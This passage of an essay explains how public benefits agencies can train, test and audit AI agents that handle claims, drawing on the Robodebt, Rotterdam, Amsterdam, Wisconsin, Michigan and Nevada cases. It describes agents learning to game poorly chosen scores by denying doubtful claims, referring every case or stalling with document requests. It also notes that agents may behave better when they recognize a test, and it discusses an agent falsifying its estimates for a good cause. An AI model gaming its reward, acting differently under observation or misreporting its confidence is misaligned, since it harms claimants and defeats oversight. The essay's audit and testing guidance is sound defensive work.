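Each of these methods depends on cases with the right answers, and an agency's archive is a poor source of them. A model trained on Robodebt's files would have learned income averaging because officials applied it consistently. Training on the Dutch files would have led a model to treat foreign parents as more suspect. Deleting the nationality field would not fully solve this, since a name or an address can partly reveal nationality.

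Denials cause a further problem because the agency rarely finds out whether the claimant was entitled. In the earlier example, where appeals exposed only 17 of 170 wrong denials, the archive would mark the other 153 as correct. In training, an agent would earn 1 point for copying one of these denials, when it should lose 19, and would lose 4 points for rightly approving the same person.

Approvals are easier to check than denials because the agency is still in touch with the household and reviewers already sample these cases. An agency might therefore correct most of its wrongful payments but hardly any of its wrongful denials, then train on data that looks better than it is.

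To fill the gap, staff could investigate a random tenth of the denials and count each one ten times in training. Some would remain unresolved because the employer has closed or the claimant has moved. Staff should keep those files, record that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and mark referral as the right answer, because dropping them would leave out the cases in which the agent most needs to recognize doubt. Provisional payments are another good source of training cases, because the agency pays people whose claims are in doubt and then learns, for many of them, whether they qualified.

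A badly chosen score can do as much harm as bad labels. If a state rewarded its agent for reducing the payment error rate, which leaves out wrongful denials, the agent would learn to recommend denial for everyone whose claim is less than certain. If workers rejected those recommendations, it might learn to ask for more documents, because some people wouldn't send them and their claims would close.

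The score for a referral also needs to be realistic. If the agency gave half a point for each referral to make the agent more cautious, the approval threshold would rise from 80% to 90%. If it gave a full point, no decision could score higher than a referral, and the agent would refer every case.

An agent can learn to refer every case even when a referral scores zero. Early in training, it might be right on only 75% of its approvals, which earns 0.75 − 1, or −0.25 points each on average. It scores better by referring everything, but then it gets no more practice at deciding. The agency can avoid this by asking the agent for a probability on every case, including those it refers, and scoring that probability against the true answer, so that the agent keeps learning.

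### Cases that differ in one fact

Even with correct labels, an agent may learn the wrong reason for an answer. If most claimants with conflicting wage records live in one city, the agent may learn to react to the city instead of the conflicting records. Matched cases help prevent this. The agency takes one file, changes a single fact, and records whether the next step should change.

In Rosa's original file, the wage database lists pay for June, and nobody has contacted her old employer yet. The right next step is to ask the employer for her last day of work.

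| Change to the file | Right next step |
|---|---|
| The last wage record is for April | Recommend approval, since nothing now contradicts her |
| The employer has confirmed that she left on May 29 | Recommend approval |
| The employer has confirmed that she worked there last week | Refer to a worker as a proposed denial |
| Her current job pays $2,100 | Refer as a proposed denial. She is over the limit even if the old job ended |
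| The risk score is 20 instead of 90 | Still ask. The score mostly repeats the wage record |
| She was born abroad | Still ask |
| Her message is in Spanish | Still ask |

Changes that should not affect the agent's answer are as important as those that should. An agent that always asked the employer would get the last three rows right without taking the file into account. The agency can avoid rewarding this by giving a point only when the agent handles both files in a pair correctly. If the right answer is "ask" for one file and "approve" for the other, an agent that always asks gets one file right but earns no point.

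Staff have to make each change consistently throughout the file. If they change Rosa's name on the form but leave the old name on her payslips, they create a new conflict, and the agent would be right to query it. They should also write some pairs that don't involve wages, such as two files that differ only in whether a grandmother buys food with the family. Otherwise the agent may improve only on problems like Rosa's.

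### If the agency orders it to deny every doubtful claim

Suppose the agency's standing instructions are to deny whenever in doubt, rather than to handle doubt carefully as we have assumed so far. Rosa's file is in doubt, so the agent has to either recommend denial or depart from its instructions. The company that built the model has usually trained it to handle this kind of conflict in some way before the agency uses it.

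In OpenAI's terms, the agency is a developer, meaning a customer that builds an application on the model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says models should obey a developer unless a higher rule from OpenAI overrides the instruction. The highest rules include not breaking the law. Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 revision left this order of authority essentially unchanged but put more emphasis on obeying the law. SNAP regulations forbid denying someone because her employer ignored a letter, so a model should refuse to issue such a denial. Where the law allows a strict policy, the model should generally carry it out.

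OpenAI also commits not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". A statewide order to deny doubtful claims might count, but the phrase is too vague for an agency or a claimant to rely on. In the revised Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to pay attention to the circumstances of people their work affects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That would include Rosa, although she gives the model no instructions.

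The 2025 version tells models to default to inaction if two of the highest rules conflict. This is a good default when an agency wants to end a benefit, because payments continue. On a new claim, inaction leaves the claimant with nothing, so a model that stops work has to pass the case to a person.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The constitution compares the operator, the business or agency that deploys Claude, to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, but give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows. Operators may limit how Claude helps users, but may not direct it to work against them.

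This last protection clearly covers Rosa if she is chatting with the agent. If the agent only reads her file on a worker's behalf, the worker is the user and Rosa is a third party. Claude should still take her interests into account, but it is less clear that the protection covers her. Under the constitution, it is also better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to get around a safeguard.

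Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models in September 2026 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The code puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). An agent following the code would leave Rosa's claim unfinished rather than invent an end date for her job. But human control alone doesn't protect her if the people in control give a bad order.

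Microsoft has not yet used the draft code in training and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others it hosts. An agency that rents another company's model through Microsoft would get that company's principles, so it needs to check which model processes its files.

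There is a good case for training the agent to obey. Legislators and officials, unlike a model, answer to the public for benefit rules. If models followed their own view of fairness, two people with the same claim could get different results because their states had bought different models. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* similarly argues that a company would be judging morality on a very broad scale if it trained models to choose among instructions by the company's view of the social good. The model may also be wrong about the law. One Federal Court judge would have agreed with an agent that refused to raise a debt against Matthew Chaplin because nobody knew when he had earned the money, but the High Court unanimously upheld the debt.

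Robodebt is the best argument for limiting an agent's obedience. The department kept averaging incomes despite repeated tribunal rulings against the practice, and a fully obedient agent would have raised the same debts faster. Using such an agent in place of staff would also have removed one of the few remaining checks, since staff can complain, go to a union or the press, or resign.

A reasonable compromise is to train the agent to follow strict but lawful policies and to refuse openly in a few clear situations. It should refuse to state as fact something the file doesn't support, to hide evidence that helps the claimant, or to recommend an adverse action that a specific rule forbids. In less clear situations, it should follow the instruction, record its concern and send it to someone with authority over the policy. If 1,000 files raise the same legal problem, the agent should report it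 once to a lawyer instead of sending separate notes to 1,000 workers.

For Rosa, the result depends on her program's rules. If they require the agency to help her get proof first, the agent should decline to recommend denial, say which rule prevents it, and refer her. If they allow denial after an honest attempt to find the proof, the agent can recommend denial, but it must give as the reason that nobody could establish whether the job had ended, not that she still works there. It also should not raise its estimate from 0.60 to 0.85 so that it can approve her, because nobody can rely on its estimates to decide cases if it falsifies them, even for a good cause.

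An agency can teach this with matched cases too, keeping the file the same and changing only the instruction from lawful to unlawful. It can't assume that a model already follows its developer's published principles. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, according to Newsroom America. There also seems to be no published test of how any of these companies' models respond when a benefits agency tells them to deny every doubtful claim.

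## Auditing the agent before and after launch

An agency has to run its own tests, starting before the agent handles a real claim. Ho and colleagues argue that US agencies already have a legal duty to evaluate these tools. Courts can't weigh the risk of a wrong decision under *Mathews* if the agency has never measured its tool's error rate.

### A test set with expert answers

The agency can start with about 1,000 past files. Two experienced workers decide each one separately, without seeing the agency's original decision, and a third settles any disagreement. They record the outcome, the right next step, and the reason for that step.

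For some files, the right answer should be "not enough evidence". An easy way to make such a file is to take one the experts could settle and remove the pages that settled it. For example, without the card statement and the payroll office's answer about the June wages, Rosa's appeal file no longer shows whether her job ended, so the right answer changes from approving her claim to asking for her last day of work.

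The agency should report the results for files without a clear answer separately. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 test files have a clear answer and 100 don't. An agent that gets 96% of the clear files right but wrongly decides 60 of the unclear ones still scores 90.4% overall. The agency should also keep the test files away from the vendor and out of training, or the agent may do well only because it has seen them.

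Even a short test can reveal questions an agent handles badly. In 2025 Ho and colleagues found unemployment chatbots in 25 states and asked each three questions. Fourteen gave a helpful answer about how to file a claim, eight about which documents to bring, and six about whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Georgia had said its chatbot correctly identified 99% of requests, but the chatbot couldn't answer the question about documents.

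The researchers then put 11 harder questions to the five chatbots that used generative AI. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got 10 right, Florida's got 9, Michigan's 7 and South Dakota's 3. None accepted a false claim that anyone unhappy with her boss can quit and collect benefits. They did much worse with sums and dates. Florida's chatbot stated the earnings rule correctly, then concluded that $7,000 was less than the required $4,500.

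These chatbots answer questions and don't decide claims, so the audit shows little about how well an agent would judge eligibility. It also had no figures for human call centers for comparison. With only 11 questions, even if they were randomly selected, a score of 10 would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%.

### Changing one trait at a time

The agency can use matched pairs of files, which can also help train the agent, to check whether the agent treats people differently because of who they are. For this test, the files in each pair differ only in the claimant's name, language or nationality.

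The most thorough published example comes from Rotterdam, which from 2017 to 2021 used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists obtained the model after nearly two years of requests, along with training data that the city disclosed by accident. The journalists made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. They repeated this test for the model's other inputs, 315 in all.

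With everything else equal, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. It was about 2.2 times as likely to flag someone with poor Dutch as someone with good Dutch. Combining traits had a larger effect. The model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

An agency needs to test matched pairs that differ in only one trait and also compare the real people in its data, because the results can be quite different. When Lighthouse Reports compared real people, parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of 1.7, but changing only parenthood gave a factor of 1.09 for people with one child. Most of the gap therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. A matched-pair test alone would have made the model look almost fair to parents. For gender, the comparison of real people understated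 the model's penalty for being a woman, because other traits partly offset it.

The journalists did not know which recipients had broken the rules, so they couldn't tell whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. The training data also underrepresented young people. It contained 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias. The city had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but never used it. It says it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias that the city couldn't remove.

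The same method works on a language model, although the agent may answer differently when it reads the same file twice. Suppose an agency tests 500 files in English and Spanish. The agent refers 20 of them only in Spanish and 5 only in English, and treats the rest the same in both languages. If the 25 differences were random, a split this uneven would happen only about four times in 1,000, so the agency should conclude that language affects referrals. A split of 13 to 12 would suggest instability but not bias. Before the test, a bilingual worker should check the translations, since a mistranslated date would create a real difference between the files.

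### Tests under pressure

An agent that handles uncertain cases well in ordinary tests may do worse when its instructions mention a backlog or a budget cut. The agency can check for this by rerunning the same files with one line added to the instructions, such as "2,000 claims are overdue and must be closed this week" or "the department has to cut spending by 10%".

The agent can reasonably approve more doubtful claims when a long queue makes referral slower, as the earlier cost formulas show. But a queue is not evidence about whether Rosa left her job, so the agent's estimate for her should stay at 0.60. Testers should therefore compare the agent's probabilities and statements of fact as well as its decisions. If, in 300 files with too little evidence, the agent recommends denial 3 times under normal instructions and 21 times after someone mentions the budget, the agency has found a serious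 problem.

The test files should look like ordinary work, with the usual scans and typing errors, because the agent might be more careful if it recognizes a test. An agency that runs such a test should share the results.

### A silent run beside human decisions

Next, the agent reads live claims and records what it would do with each one, but workers don't see its answers and decide as usual. A panel then examines the cases where the agent's answer differed from the worker's, without knowing which answer came from the agent.

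The panel should also check some of the cases on which the agent and the workers agreed. Suppose they disagree on 240 of 2,000 claims, and the panel finds that the agent was right in 130, the workers in 80 and neither in 30. The panel also checks 300 of the other 1,760 claims and finds that both were wrong in 9, which suggests they were both wrong in about 53 of the 1,760. The agent's error rate is then about 8% (80 + 30 + 53 out of 2,000), compared with 11% for the workers. Without the second check, the agency would miss about a third of the agent's errors.

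Amsterdam ran a similar test on Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. The city also checked its own caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

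Whether the model was unfair depended on the measure. These are the figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Chance of a flag for someone whose application was fine | 25.86% | 43.88% |

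The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. When two groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, a model generally can't treat them equally on all of these measures, so an agency has to choose one before it sees the results. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. An honest applicant would probably care more about her own chance of an unnecessary investigation, which is shown in the last row.

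The city then gave different weights to the past cases used in training, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In 2023 it began a live pilot covering nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000 plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

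Some of the reversal may have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, and half the applicants were women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 3,200 people in each group. The city was still right to stop, because it couldn't show that the model was fair, and the model wasn't working as intended anyway.

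Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it had to rely on the city to run its tests and return totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. An agency should keep some claims under the old process while it evaluates the new one.

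A silent run can't show how claimants respond to the agent's letters or how workers respond to its suggestions. In 1989 the US tax agency tested software that guided its phone staff through questions to ask callers, and accuracy appeared to rise by 21%. Government auditors then noted that the agency hadn't checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, as Ho and colleagues recount. The last step before a full launch should therefore be a small live pilot that assigns claims at random to workers with and without the agent.

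### Checking decisions after launch

Testing needs to continue after launch, as Wisconsin's experience shows. During the pandemic, the state used a machine-learning model to decide which held unemployment claims to release for payment and which to leave for a worker. An official later said that the model "made no mistakes", but state auditors found projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8% over six months, according to Ho and colleagues. The agency had tested the model before launch but had no proper procedure for monitoring it afterwards, and it rejected the auditors' call for continued testing.

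After launch, the agency's main check is to have reviewers decide past cases again. Each month it draws random samples of approvals, denials and referrals. A reviewer gets each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the agent's recommendation or the worker's answer. For referrals, the reviewer also notes whether one phone call or record could have settled the case sooner.

Rereading a file won't reveal every error. A reviewer might accept the phone note in Rosa's file, just as the first worker did. For a share of the denials, reviewers should therefore also contact the claimant, the employer or the bank.

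Two reviewers should decide some of the same files, because their disagreement limits how precisely the agency can measure the agent. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If each reviewer approved 85% of claims at random, they would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Actual agreement of 90% is therefore only about 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which a standard statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses as 0.61. If kappa is low, the agency should clarify the rules before it attributes errors to the agent.

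The agency should also track how many people give up and how long people wait, particularly in the slowest tenth of cases. Suppose 180 of 1,000 people never reply when the agent asks them for a document, compared with 120 of 1,000 who get a letter from a worker. Staff trace 100 of the 180 and find that 40 qualified, which suggests that about 72 eligible households dropped out. Staff reviewing denials would find no error in many of these cases, because the file shows a request and no answer.

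### How many cases to check

For a random sample of n decisions with an error rate of p, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If reviewers find 40 mistakes in a random sample of 400 denials, the sample's error rate is 10% and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 3 points. The true rate is then probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. The total number of denials hardly matters, so a sample of 400 is about as informative for 100,000 denials as for 10,000.

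An audit sample can contain no mistakes even when the agent makes some. If 1% of denials were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An agency that finds none in 300 can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. After 100 clean cases, it can only say the rate is probably below 3%.

Comparing two groups takes many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed in each group is about

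7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For error rates of 10% and 15%, this is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 680 per group. With 100 in each group, the agency would miss the difference about four times in five. A small state may need a year to collect 680 denials of Spanish speakers, so matched pairs are especially useful there because they need fewer files.

An agency that compares 20 pairs of groups every month should expect about one false alarm a month. It can check a surprising result on a fresh sample, but it should have a worker double-check adverse actions against the affected group in the meantime.

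The work is affordable. At an hour each, 400 re-decisions every quarter take about as much time as one full-time reviewer has.

### What Michigan's and Nevada's figures leave out

States are buying AI tools to find SNAP payment errors, but little evidence about them is public. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested.

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks cases for errors before a worker approves them. It runs on Google's Vertex AI, according to Michigan Advance, and the state wants it to scan every case. Blake reports that it made 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, an average of about $9 per review. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that the official who gave these figures linked the $150,000 to about 1,500 of the reviews, an average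 of $100 each.

The two readings lead to different conclusions. Suppose the average case is worth $300 a month and 10% of the money is wrong, which is close to Michigan's rate. The 17,500 cases would then contain about $525,000 in errors a month, so the tool would have found less than a third. But 1,500 average cases would contain only $45,000 in errors, so the tool would have flagged more than three times the expected amount. That would mean either that it was very good at choosing cases with errors or that many of its flags were wrong.

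The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case, and such error rates can be high. California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a vendor's software had marked as possible fraud, and 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate, according to Ho and colleagues. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has requested records on MiCARA to learn whether it makes more mistakes on complicated applications or on those from people who speak English as a second language.

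The software company SAS supplies Nevada with a tool that ranks SNAP cases by risk, under a deal announced in June (SAS 2026). Blake reports that the state has spent about $1 million, and that SAS says the tool helped workers find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. At that rate, the overpayments found would equal the tool's cost in about eight months. However, Nevada pays no share of SNAP benefits until October 2027. Even at the highest share, 15%, the state would then save only $19,500 a month directly and would need more than four years to recover $1 million. The tool would be worth much more if it moved Nevada into a lower cost-share bracket, but the bracket depends on the official error rate, not on SAS's count of overpayments.

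Nevada says that the tool has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. To establish that, the state would have to find out what happened to a sample of flagged households, including those that stopped replying.

To judge either tool, the public would need these figures:

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Number of flags, and the share that workers confirmed from original documents | How often the tool wrongly flags a household |
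| Errors in a random sample of cases it did not flag | How much it misses |
| Errors per 100 flagged cases and per 100 cases chosen at random | Whether it does better than chance |
| Overpayments and underpayments, separately | Whether it also helps households that should get more |
| Extra days of waiting for flagged households whose cases were correct | The harm from wrong flags |
| Flagged households that lost benefits or gave up, and how many of them qualified | Wrongful denials that the tool led to |
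| Staff hours spent on flags | The full cost |
| All of the above by language, disability and household size | Whether some groups bear more of the harm |

Two other states could still collect these figures from the start. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same SAS technology and expects to have it fully running by early 2027, so it has time for a silent run. Florida's lawmakers approved $4 million for a similar purpose. Garcia's *Florida may hire an AI vendor* reports that legislative leaders added the money just before finalizing the budget. That left little time for anyone to ask for a testing plan, but the state can still write one into the contract.

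### Who should audit, and what to publish

The agency's own quality staff can do the monthly checks, provided they don't report to the manager responsible for the payment error rate, because that manager looks better if nobody counts wrongful denials. The vendor should supply access and logs but shouldn't evaluate its own product.

An outside body should repeat some of the work every year. A state auditor is a good choice because it can usually demand records, and Wisconsin's auditors found errors that the state's unemployment agency had missed. A state's AI office may be less able to do this. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that a survey by the association of state technology chiefs found that many of the new AI leadership roles lack staff, funding and authority.

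Researchers and journalists can also help audit the agent without seeing personal data. They can write the tests and have the agency run them and return totals, as in Amsterdam. This takes some trust in the agency, so the state auditor should verify a few of the results.

Claimants should have a say in what counts as failure. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped some inputs, including age, after the council objected. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to end, partly because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead. Whether such a council should have a veto is a political question, but it should at least help choose the fairness measure and the rules for stopping before the results come in.

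The agency should publish every test result, including error rates for both workers and the agent, with the date, number of cases and model version. It should also publish its stop rules and report each time one applies, but it must keep the test files secret. Amsterdam did well to list Smart Check in a public register, where the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process and picked out applications better than staff did. The pilot contradicted both statements. An agency should label such claims as pre-launch results and replace them once it has live results.

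### When to stop the agent

An agency should set its stop rules before launch, because afterwards it will have spent money and may be tempted to explain away bad results. The numbers below are proposals that no law or study sets, and an agency could reasonably choose others.

| Result | Proposed response |
|---|---|
| Before launch, the agent recommends denial in any of 300 test files with too little evidence | Don't launch |
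| In matched pairs, changing a name, language or nationality shifts answers in one direction, with less than a 1% probability of chance | Don't launch, or stop using the agent for that step |
| An adverse notice goes out without a worker's approval | Block all the agent's notices the same day |
| Reviewers find 29 or more errors in 400 denials that the agent recommended | Stop its denial recommendations and recheck those made since the last good audit |
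| A flagging tool finds less than twice as many errors per 100 cases as random checks do | Stop the flags |
| The share of people who wait more than 30 days, or give up, is 5 points higher than under the old process | Return new claims to the old process |
| The agency has not finished a quarterly audit on time | Suspend the agent until it has |

The limit of 29 errors is based on the earlier denial threshold of 5%. If the true error rate were 5%, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 errors on average, and chance would produce 29 or more only about 3% of the time.

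The rule on flagging tools would have stopped Rotterdam from using its model, which the city's evaluation found to be only 50% better than random selection. In random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, so roughly 32 of every 100 people the model flagged would have broken one. The other 68 would have been investigated, sometimes with a home visit, despite having done nothing wrong.

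Strict limits on the agent can do harm if the workers who replace it perform worse. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. If an agency's workers wrongly deny 12% of claims without the agent and 8% with it, the agency would probably have to remove the agent under the limit of 29, and more people would be wrongly denied. The agency could instead keep the agent and have a second worker check every denial until the agency finds the cause of the errors. It should not make that exception for unapproved notices or for bias in the matched pairs.

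Agencies should repeat the tests for each new version of the model, since it may behave differently on the same files. According to Ho and colleagues, federal guidance advises US agencies to require vendors to restore the previous version if an update performs worse. States could put the same requirement in their contracts.
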